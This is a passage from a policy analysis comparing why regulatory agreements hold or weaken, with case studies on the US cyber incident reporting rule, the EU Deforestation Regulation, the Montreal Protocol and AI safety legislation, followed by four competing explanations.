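CISA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October. It was still there on 11 November, according to federal regulatory records cited by MeriTalk. The review can take up to 90 days, or until 30 December, and The National Law Review expected the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until it does, CIRCIA does not require companies to report attacks to CISA, though they can do so voluntarily.

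Industry objections only partly explained the delay. CISA had lost staff and had no confirmed director. Lauren Boas Hayes, who had run the CIRCIA programme, thought the October deadline was always going to be difficult to meet without a confirmed director. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who helped write the law, said the administration had "burned seven months doing nothing" when it could have been consulting companies.

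Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, supported the delay as long as CISA used it to take account of companies' views. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, called better visibility into significant cyber incidents "a top priority" but wanted CISA to "realign the rule with Congress's original intent". Both accepted the law's purpose but disputed its coverage. Congress had told CISA to decide the coverage, so it is hard to say who was right about what Congress intended.

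### Why the opposition came late

A company has little reason to oppose a law before it knows whether the law applies to it. In March 2022, a food wholesaler could not tell whether CISA would treat it as critical infrastructure. Two years later, it could use CISA's size test to see that it was covered and estimate what it would have to do. Similarly, a finance chief who read Section 404 in 2002 could not have foreseen the 2004 auditing standard.

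The rule-making process also gives companies several opportunities to object. After the comment period and the public meetings, *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, advised companies with remaining concerns to request meetings with the White House while it reviewed the rule. The draft was not public at that stage, so companies had to argue about a text they had not seen. Those who would benefit from the rule, such as hospitals, have much less reason to attend, because they cannot know that an early warning would save them from an attack next year.

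The duties Congress wrote into the statutes have lasted better than the details it delegated. Participants at the June meetings complained about the 72-hour deadline, but CISA replied that organisations could send an incomplete report and add to it later. Caleb Skeath, a lawyer who follows the rule, told CyberScoop that the administration could change only so much without going back to Congress. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, regulators could make the audits cheaper and postpone them for small companies, but only Congress could exempt those companies permanently.

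Delegation also made the laws easier to fix. Congress could not have written a good auditing standard in the summer of 2002, and if it had put a bad one into the statute, it would have had to pass another Act to correct it. The oversight board replaced its own standard three years after issuing it.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two laws. Large companies began to comply with Section 404 a little over two years after it passed, so by the time complaints peaked they had already paid for the most expensive year, and repeal would not have returned that money. Small companies had never started the audits, so Congress could exempt them without wasting money already spent. No organisation has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA, so companies of every size still have a reason to ask for more time.

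American AI laws also delegate some of their most expensive decisions, including any rules New York's new office adds to the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety plans could cost developers much more than having to publish a plan, but developers that support the bill today have not yet seen those requirements.

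## Deforestation and ozone: one agreement that fractured and one that held

In April 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban goods produced on newly cleared forest land from European shops. The EU has since postponed that law twice and reduced many of its duties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, instead became stricter. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, and five years later rich countries had committed to ending it by 1996. Both agreements imposed costs on industries in many countries, so the differences between them may help explain why some coalitions survive such costs.

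### Tracing coffee to the plot where it grew

The European Parliament passed the EU Deforestation Regulation by 552 votes to 44, with 43 abstentions (European Parliament, *Parliament adopts new law to fight global deforestation*, 2023). The law covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them, such as chocolate and furniture. A company may sell these products in the EU only if they did not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020 and were produced in compliance with local law. The law does not ban any country's goods outright.

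A coffee importer therefore has to find the coordinates of each plot where the beans grew. It must assess the risk of deforestation there and submit a due diligence statement to an EU database. Inspectors can check the coordinates against satellite images and use DNA analysis to test where a product came from. They check 9 percent of companies that buy from high-risk countries, 3 percent for standard-risk countries and 1 percent for low-risk ones. The maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of a company's annual turnover in the EU.

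The law as first passed required a statement from almost every large company that handled the goods. A single shipment of cocoa could need separate statements from the importer, the chocolate maker and the supermarket chain, although the importer was closest to the farm.

### Objections from growers, foresters and traders

Seventeen producer countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, complained in a joint letter in September 2023 that the EU was applying one model to very different local conditions. They were particularly worried about smallholders. An importer that buys from 5,000 small farms has to collect coordinates for each one, and may find it cheaper to buy from three plantations instead.

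Countries with little deforestation had a different complaint. According to *EU Commission Publishes Simplification Review Report on Deforestation Regulation* (Bolla and Babcock, 2026), the United States objected to providing statements and coordinates for countries where the risk was negligible, and the EU's later review did not address this objection. European foresters and farmers also had to file paperwork whenever they sold their own timber or cattle. Some critics proposed a "zero-risk" category for countries with little deforestation, with few duties or none. This would have spared many careful producers the paperwork, but it would also have given traders a reason to send timber from a high-risk country through an exempt one and relabel it.

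Companies further down the supply chain objected to checking work that their suppliers had already done. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' lobby, classed the regulation as both an administrative burden and a barrier to cross-border trade in its *Mapping of regulatory burden* (2025).

### Two postponements

The law was due to apply to large companies from 30 December 2024. That month, Parliament and the national governments gave everyone another year to prepare, as the Commission had proposed.

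The EU's own database was partly responsible for the second delay. During 2025 the Commission realised that companies would use it far more than expected and that it might fail. The law's design contributed to the heavy use, since each shipment could generate several statements. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), the amending law, also cites the Draghi report on competitiveness, which critics of EU regulation used in the debate over the Digital Omnibus as well.

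Parliament approved the second delay in its final vote by 405 to 242, with 8 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*. About 62 percent of those who took part supported the delay, while 86 percent had supported the original law. In November 2025, Parliament had adopted its position with the support of the centre-right European People's Party and far-right groups, as European Newsroom's *Strike two EU deforestation law faces fresh setback* reported. The European People's Party had also supplied the law's lead negotiator, Christophe Hansen, who said in 2023 that consumers could "rest assured" about their chocolate and coffee. An election took place in between, but the party's change of position is still close to a breakdown in the sense used for the AI cases.

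The second amendment also changed who had to do the work:

- Only the first company to place a product on the EU market, or to export it, files a due diligence statement. The next company in the chain keeps the reference number, and companies after that do not have to.
- Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries make one simplified declaration instead of filing repeatedly. They can give a postal address in place of coordinates.
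- Books and other printed products are exempt.

Large importers still had the central duty to trace goods to the plot of land they came from. The duplicated statements were worth cutting, because a supermarket that repeats an importer's claim adds little evidence. But the amendment also cancelled separate studies on whether to extend the law and moved the law's general review to 2030.

### The companies that had already paid

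Some companies opposed the delays, and Nestlé, Ferrero and the commodity trader Olam Agri were among those that objected to the second. They had invested in tracing their supplies, and each delay let competitors sell untraced goods for another year.

Suppose tracing adds €50 to the cost of a tonne of coffee. A company that imports 20,000 tonnes a year and started tracing on time would have spent €2 million more than an unprepared rival over the two years of postponement. It might recover some of this from customers who want traceable coffee, but the law was supposed to impose the same cost on its rivals.

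The second amendment required the Commission to review the law again by April 2026, so these companies had reason to fear a third delay. The review did not change the dates or the main text, which eased the concerns of environmental groups and of companies that had already invested, according to ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs*.

The same article reports the Commission's estimate that its simplifications together had cut annual compliance costs from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion, mainly through lighter rules for small producers. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) puts the benefits at about €7 billion a year, from 208,000 hectares of forest saved and 49 million tonnes of emissions avoided. On these figures, the benefits are less than the original law would have cost but about three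 and a half times the cost of the amended one. This comparison uses the same benefits for both versions, so it favours the amended law if the lighter duties save less forest. The Commission was also defending its own simplifications.

The law had some effect before it applied to anyone. The Commission cites research by the non-profit Forest Trends, which counted more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law in at least 25 producer countries. Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms, for example, and Honduras has shipped fully traceable coffee to the EU.

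### Where the law stood at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, the law was still due to apply to large companies from 30 December and to most small ones from 30 June 2027. A September 2026 regulation changed the list of products, and the products it added will be covered from 30 December 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* (2026).

Some governments were not ready to enforce it. In November the Commission began legal proceedings against Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not appointed enforcement authorities or had not told the Commission about them, and against Bulgaria because it had appointed none for rubber (Star.gr's *Κομισιόν Παραπέμπει Την Ελλάδα Στο Ευρω-Δικαστήριο*). Their deadline had been December 2023. According to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), Ireland was still working on its penalties, which could include imprisonment and fines of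 up to €10 million or 4 percent of EU turnover.

### How the ozone treaty became stricter

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers also used them to make foam and clean electronics. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974, and in 1985 British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

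The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting every refrigerator. The treaty weighted each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, with a tonne of CFC-11 counting as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so each country could choose the cheapest combination of cuts.

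Three other provisions helped to keep countries in the treaty:

- **Trade.** Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose export markets. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these restrictions were essential, because they removed the advantage of staying out and taking over production from countries that had joined.
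- **Money.** Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join without financial help, so in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if both countries joined, which they soon did.
- **Adjustments.** Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the decision bound everyone without a new ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

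Members could also have used the power to adjust the limits to weaken them. They sped up the cuts instead because substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than they had expected. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the historian and policy scholar Edward Parson gives much of the credit to expert panels that included engineers from the affected industries. There, the engineers could learn from one another how to replace CFCs, and governments got a realistic account of what was possible.

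### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American company, was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous, and it spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was insufficient. It largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits.

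Even then DuPont did not support a complete phase-out of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not yet show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

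Historians disagree about why the company changed its position. The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), emphasised a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded governments and, in time, industry. His account fits the events of March 1988 very well but explains the first change less well, because in September 1986 nobody had yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses.

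James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasised profit in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while the replacements would sell for more and fewer companies had the expertise to make them. European negotiators suspected that DuPont already had substitutes ready, but the company said in 1986 that it would need about five years to bring them to market. Parson rejects the idea that DuPont changed its position because it already had a technical lead.

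The threat of American regulation is the explanation that best fits the events of 1986. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to restrict CFCs. The United States had already banned most aerosol uses in 1978, while European producers largely escaped such limits. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American companies feared the United States would again impose limits that Europe did not. If DuPont was going to face limits anyway, it was better off if its European rivals faced them too.

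These explanations are compatible. Regulation made some cuts likely, new science made larger cuts hard to oppose, and DuPont could expect sales of substitutes to offset some of its losses. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so misjudging those sales would have done the company little financial harm.

### The conditions that differed

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | EU Deforestation Regulation |
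|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available for most aerosols; others followed within several years | Goods from other land, but only with proof of where they came from |
| Who had to act first | A small number of chemical companies | Importers, farmers and foresters in many countries |
| Checking compliance | Factory output and customs records | Coordinates, satellite images and DNA tests for individual plots |
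| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade with members | Loss of the EU market, though producers can sell elsewhere |
| Help for those who lose | A fund for the additional costs of poorer countries | Technical help and training, but no equivalent fund |

The two agreements also had very different ratios of benefits to costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The government expected the ozone treaty to bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, or about $170 in benefits for every dollar spent. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined. With a margin that large, a government can be badly wrong about the cost and still have good reason to comply. The deforestation law's estimated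 benefits are much closer to its costs, and many of them go to people outside the EU.

Once DuPont had spent heavily on substitutes, it wanted governments to keep the phase-out, because its new products would otherwise have to compete with cheap CFCs. Nestlé and Ferrero had also invested in complying and had the same interest in keeping the deforestation deadline, but they were opposed by several national governments and by many companies and farmers that had not yet spent money on complying.

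Almost all of these conditions favoured the ozone treaty, so comparing the two agreements cannot show which mattered most. A later dispute within the treaty gives better evidence. Members agreed that industrial countries would stop most use of methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, by 2005. Only a few companies made most of it, and the treaty's trade rules and fund were still in place. But American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no substitute that worked as well at an acceptable price. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and some Californian strawberry growers kept using the chemical until 2016. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), a study of the negotiations, Brian Gareau criticised members for giving so much weight to the growers' economic losses. The treaty had held for CFCs under much the same rules,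 so the lack of a cheap substitute probably made the difference.

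## Four explanations compared across the cases

Members of the ozone treaty made an agreed duty stricter. In most of the other cases, a dispute over one or two terms led to a delay, an exemption or a weaker duty.

| Case | Endorsed aim | Disputed term | Who resisted | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing before release | Outside testing of new models | Up to 90 days of government access | Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks | Period fell to 30 days | Voluntary testing of five developers' models |
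| Anthropic's pause pledge | No development without adequate safeguards | Pausing while rivals continued | Anthropic | Company dropped the pledge | Regular risk reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside testing and safety frameworks | Procedures that Meta said exceeded the AI Act | Meta; xAI on copyright | Discrimination left the list of compulsory risks | Outside evaluation, incident deadlines |
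| EU training-data summaries | Transparency about training data | Level of detail | Large developers | Broad ranges replaced exact figures | Public summaries |
| EU high-risk rules | Duties for AI in hiring, credit and products | Start date without standards | European companies, some governments | Delays of 12 to 16 months | Most of the duties |
| EU compute threshold | Safety duties above 10^25 FLOP | The number itself | France, Germany | Nothing by April 2026 | The threshold |
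| Colorado's AI Act | Protection from discrimination by AI | Duty of care, liability | Technology companies, Governor Polis | A weaker law replaced it | Records and notices |
| California's SB 1047 | Prevention of catastrophic harm | Shutdown, audits, limits on release | Governor Newsom, parts of the industry | Veto, then a lighter law | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Release ban, fines, 72-hour deadline | Governor Hochul, industry lobbyists | Ban removed, maximum fines cut by at least 90 percent | The deadline and public plans |
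| FRONTIER Act | National duties for developers | Limits on state laws | State legislators, some safety groups | One sponsor proposed a floor | The bill's safety duties, not yet law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Audited financial controls | Cost of the audits | Companies, especially small ones | Cheaper standard, exemption for small companies | Audits at large companies |
| Cyber incident reporting | Early warning of serious attacks | Who must report | Industry groups | No final rule by November 2026 | The 72-hour duty in the statute |
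| EU deforestation law | No goods from newly cleared forest | Tracing and repeated statements | Producer countries, foresters, traders | Two one-year delays, fewer statements | Tracing by importers |
| Montreal Protocol | Cuts in CFCs | Complete phase-out | DuPont, until March 1988 | Members tightened the limits | The phase-out |

Duties that could keep a finished model off the market fared worst, while most duties to report or disclose survived in some form.

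### A cost above the sceptic's limit

A person who judges a safety rule only by its expected effect should support it when:

probability of disaster × loss × share of the risk that the rule removes > cost

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a rule would reduce the risk by 1 percent, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 0.1 percent should pay up to $10 million for the rule, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should pay up to $1 billion. Both would accept a rule that cost $8 million. If it cost $80 million, about what a 30-day delay would cost the developer of a model that earns $1 billion a year, the first person would reject it, even though their view of AI had not changed.

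People who agree about the danger can disagree about the rule. Suppose two people both put the probability of the same disaster at 1 percent, but one expects an audit to remove 1 percent of the risk and the other expects 0.01 percent. The first should pay up to $100 million for the audit and the second only $1 million. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was partly this kind of disagreement. He accepted that catastrophe was possible but doubted that a rule for the largest models would do much to prevent it.

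People disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its last launch even though they, too, had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments. The paper also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, someone can justify almost any sacrifice by imagining a large enough loss. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for people who accept those claims, but sceptics refuse to make the sacrifice because they don't accept them.

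A company has a lower limit than a citizen with the same beliefs because it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a developer would bear $10 billion of the $1 trillion loss, since its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, and so would receive 1 percent of the benefit. Even if its executives put the probability at 10 percent, the company should spend no more than $10 million on the rule, the same limit as the sceptical citizen's.

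This may be why Anthropic could keep warning of severe risks after dropping its pledge to pause. It may also explain why a developer would support a law requiring precautions it would not take alone. If the law delays every company by 30 days, none loses customers to a rival that did not wait, so the cost to each is lower.

The cost calculation explains the American order on testing well. Trump refused to sign a version with a 90-day period but signed a nearly identical one with a 30-day period. It explains New York less well. The highest estimate of first-year paperwork costs there was $1.4 million for each developer, or $7 million for five, while Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores alone. Its donors may have wanted to deter more expensive laws elsewhere, but if so, they were reacting to costs that no legislature had yet imposed.

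The explanation is hard to disprove if it counts feared future costs, because almost any resistance then looks rational. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask people for their probability estimates and the highest cost they would accept. They would have to do this before legislators settle the terms, then check who withdraws support as the cost rises.

The model also explains little about the EU's high-risk rules, because discrimination by hiring software is not a rare catastrophe whose probability optimists and pessimists dispute. The companies that wanted a delay complained mainly that they didn't know how to comply.

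### Vague words that hid a disagreement

Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people with different values reach a common decision. Sunstein focused mainly on people who agree on a particular result but not on the theory behind it. Two judges can support the same ruling, one because it protects liberty and the other because it follows precedent. He distinguished this from agreement on a general principle among people who disagree about what it requires. People may all favour racial equality, for example, but disagree about affirmative action.

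Agreement on a duty to report an incident within 72 hours is the kind that the judges reach. Optimists and pessimists support the duty for different reasons, but both know what the company has to do. The promise of "context-appropriate transparency" at Bletchley is closer to the agreement on racial equality. The signatories could all accept the principle and still disagree about every document a company might have to publish.

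If vague wording causes breakdowns, conflict should center on the terms an agreement left open. That happened with cyber incident reporting, where Congress set the deadline but let an agency decide who had to meet it, and the main dispute became who would be covered. The 2023 testing promises also did not specify a length of time, so a company could publicly endorse testing and oppose a 90-day period without contradicting anything it had signed.

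Vague wording can hide a disagreement until someone makes it precise, but it cannot explain the other disputes, in which parties went back on terms that were already clear. Every EU government could read the date for the high-risk rules before voting for it, and the deforestation law also had a fixed date. The 72 hours that Hochul proposed changing to 15 days was equally clear, and Anthropic had written its own pledge to pause.

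The AI Act set exact dates for vague duties, such as "appropriate" accuracy. Governments knew when companies had to comply but not what tests the companies would have to pass. The lack of standards became a practical problem only as the date approached, so the vague wording probably contributed to the later retreat from the deadline.

### Agreements that asked for little

Political scientists have had a similar argument about treaties. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, even though few treaties include penalties for violations, and several scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters much less than people had assumed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this reasoning overlooked how states choose their treaties.

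They compared the mistake to that of a school board member who attends local concerts, finds that orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals make no more errors than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states prefer agreements they can keep, so a high rate of compliance may show only that their treaties demand little.

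Downs and colleagues therefore measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff. Each would gain from a joint cut, but would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complied. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. A deeper agreement needs a larger punishment because each side has more to gain by breaking it.

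They found the same pattern in the history of trade. Countries had used sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When they later agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The naval treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time and had the most violations. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced.

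By this standard, the promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework was shallow for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had one. Their compliance is weak evidence that they would keep a promise that required them to change more. Anthropic's pledge to pause could have required a much larger change in its behaviour, and the company withdrew it when no outsider could penalise it for doing so.

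Most training-data summaries appeared only in the year when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, which makes them a rough test of enforcement. By then, companies had also had more time and released more models, so the threat of fines does not account for the whole increase.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of the scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised, thought that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They attributed most violations to ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to comply, or changes in economic and social conditions. On this view, the best remedies are better ways to resolve disputes, more transparency, and technical and financial help, which can provide a country with trained inspectors when punishment would not.

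This explanation fits the EU's high-risk rules, where standards were late and some governments had not appointed authorities. It also fits the deforestation law, whose database might have failed under the expected load. It doesn't fit the late and vague training-data summaries, because small developers wrote better ones than much richer companies did.

Both views can therefore be correct about different cases, but they call for different responses. A fine would not have produced the missing European standards sooner, and more guidance would probably not persuade a developer to disclose a source that could lead to a lawsuit.

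The comparison with treaties is imperfect, because an American state can sue a company more easily than one country can punish another. The disagreement also extends to the Montreal Protocol, which Downs and colleagues considered shallow, noting that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. Their judgment fits the original target better than the later complete phase-out, which demanded more. But members could also restrict trade with countries that stayed outside, so the phase-out's success does not contradict their claim that deep agreements need enforcement.

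### Concentrated costs and many approvals

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought conflict over a policy depends on who bears its burdens and who benefits. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson had sent students into government agencies to test economic theories of regulation. He especially doubted "capture" theory, which holds that industries come to control the agencies that regulate them. He set out his alternative in the book's last chapter.

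As Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, explains, Wilson classified changes in policy by whether they concentrate costs and benefits on a few people or disperse them among many. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching sheet, names the four combinations:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics, as in telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics, as in closing loopholes |
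| **Many pay** | Client politics, as in spending on rivers and harbours | Majoritarian politics |

Laws on frontier models belong in the top right-hand cell. A few developers pay to comply, while the benefits go to millions of people who may never know that a rule protected them. Each developer therefore has a much stronger reason to hire lobbyists than almost any voter has to attend a hearing on incident definitions. Such a law usually needs an energetic sponsor, and often a scandal, to overcome this imbalance. Bores and Wiener were such sponsors, and the Hugging Face attack provided the scandal for Obernolte and Trahan.

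Copyright disputes belong in the top left-hand cell, because publishers and musicians have as much to gain as developers have to lose. Both sides are organised, and neither has won outright. The EU required summaries of training data but kept them general, and the British government ended up without a preferred policy.

The theory of concentrated costs is better at predicting who will lobby than who will win. The EU's duties on general-purpose models fall on a handful of companies, yet they took effect on schedule, while legislators delayed the high-risk rules, which spread costs among thousands of companies. The ozone treaty also survived, although a few chemical companies bore much of the initial cost.

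A policy can fail even when almost nobody opposes it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied one such failure in *Implementation* (1973). O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011) that the US Economic Development Administration paid for construction in Oakland, California, that was supposed to create permanent jobs for minorities. Money was available, local people seemed to support the project and there was little open conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of separate approvals the project needed.

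A project that needs many approvals can fail even if no single official opposes it. Suppose it needs 70 approvals and has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one. Its chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49 percent. If the chance for each approval is 95 percent, the chance of getting all 70 falls to about 3 percent.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for these probabilities and concluded that the model fitted only one special case. The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. If supporters can try twice for each approval, with the same 99 percent chance each time, their chance of getting all 70 rises above 99 percent. They can also bundle approvals, as Congress did when it put the cyber reporting law into a spending bill.

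It is also unrealistic to treat the approvals as independent, since the November 2026 elections changed the prospects of AI legislation in both houses of Congress at once. Requiring several approvals also protects existing rules as well as obstructing new ones. The European Commission, for example, could not suspend the AI Act without Parliament and the Council. But both approved the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in about eight months, so the number of approvals mattered less than whether the people giving them wanted the same thing.

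CISA's unfinished rule is closer to the Oakland case. Most participants accepted the aim, but each step took more time or gave someone another chance to ask for changes.

### Ordinary bargains over imperfect rules

Many of these events may not need a special explanation. Legislators often announce a demanding rule, hear from the people who would pay for it, and settle for less. Someone who supports a rule's aim and later asks for better terms has not necessarily broken an agreement.

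Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, treated a policy's chance of adoption as part of choosing a good policy. He argued that this chance depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined how ten pieces of environmental legislation spread costs and benefits, for example by phasing in duties or coupling them with other legislation.

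A supporter might accept a weaker law if its better chance of passing gives it a higher expected benefit. Suppose a strict bill would prevent $100 million in harm a year but has a 30 percent chance of passing, while a weaker one would prevent $60 million and has an 80 percent chance. The expected benefit is $30 million a year for the strict bill and $48 million for the weaker one. The sponsors of the RAISE Act faced this kind of choice when they thought Hochul would probably veto their bill.

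Company resistance also removed some badly designed duties, such as the repeated deforestation statements, the second audit opinion under Sarbanes-Oxley and New York's vaguely worded release ban. In each case, the companies had a self-interested reason to object, but the defect they identified was real.

Poor design doesn't explain all the changes. European companies could have kept logs without waiting for a standard, but the Omnibus postponed that duty too. New York stopped requiring companies to report the theft of a model's weights unless it led to death or injury. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act later included a duty to report such thefts in their bill, so they evidently thought it was workable.

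The bargaining account is most convincing when a party had never accepted the final terms. That describes Hochul, and to a large extent Meta, which objected to the Code of Practice while others were still writing it. The account is less convincing for the EU governments, which had finished bargaining over the AI Act when they voted for its dates. But phasing in the duties may have made the Act easier to pass, because nobody had to comply immediately, and also given opponents time to reopen the bargain before the duties took effect.

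### What a sample of broken agreements cannot show

Most of these cases became well known because an agreement came under strain, so they cannot show how often agreements break down. Suppose legislatures pass 100 popular safety rules and later weaken 10 of them. A researcher who studies those 10 and only 3 of the rest will find a breakdown in 77 percent of the sample, although the true rate is 10 percent. The table includes only a few state AI laws, but CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025.

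Selecting cases this way also makes it harder to identify a cause. Vague wording appears in many of the agreements that broke down, but it also appears in the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, which most leading developers kept. Without a larger group of agreements that held, nobody can tell whether vagueness makes a breakdown more likely or is just common in political texts.

Sponsors often abandon a demanding proposal before a vote because they know it would fail, so even a complete list of enacted laws would omit these failures. Omitting them makes agreement look more durable than it is, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about treaties. Choosing well-known breakdowns has the opposite effect.

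Comparing rules within one law avoids part of the problem. The same governments approved the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and its high-risk rules in a single vote, then postponed the high-risk rules but kept the dates for the general-purpose duties. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI safety cannot explain that difference, but one law is not enough to tell the other possible causes apart.

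A better sample would start with rules that won broad support, instead of rules that broke down. Researchers could take every AI law that a state legislature passed in 2025 with at least two-thirds support, list its duties, and check two years later which ones still applied. They could also record whether each duty had clear terms, what it cost, who paid, and whether companies had guidance. By the end of 2027, they would know how often duties broke down and have enough surviving duties to test all four explanations more fairly.
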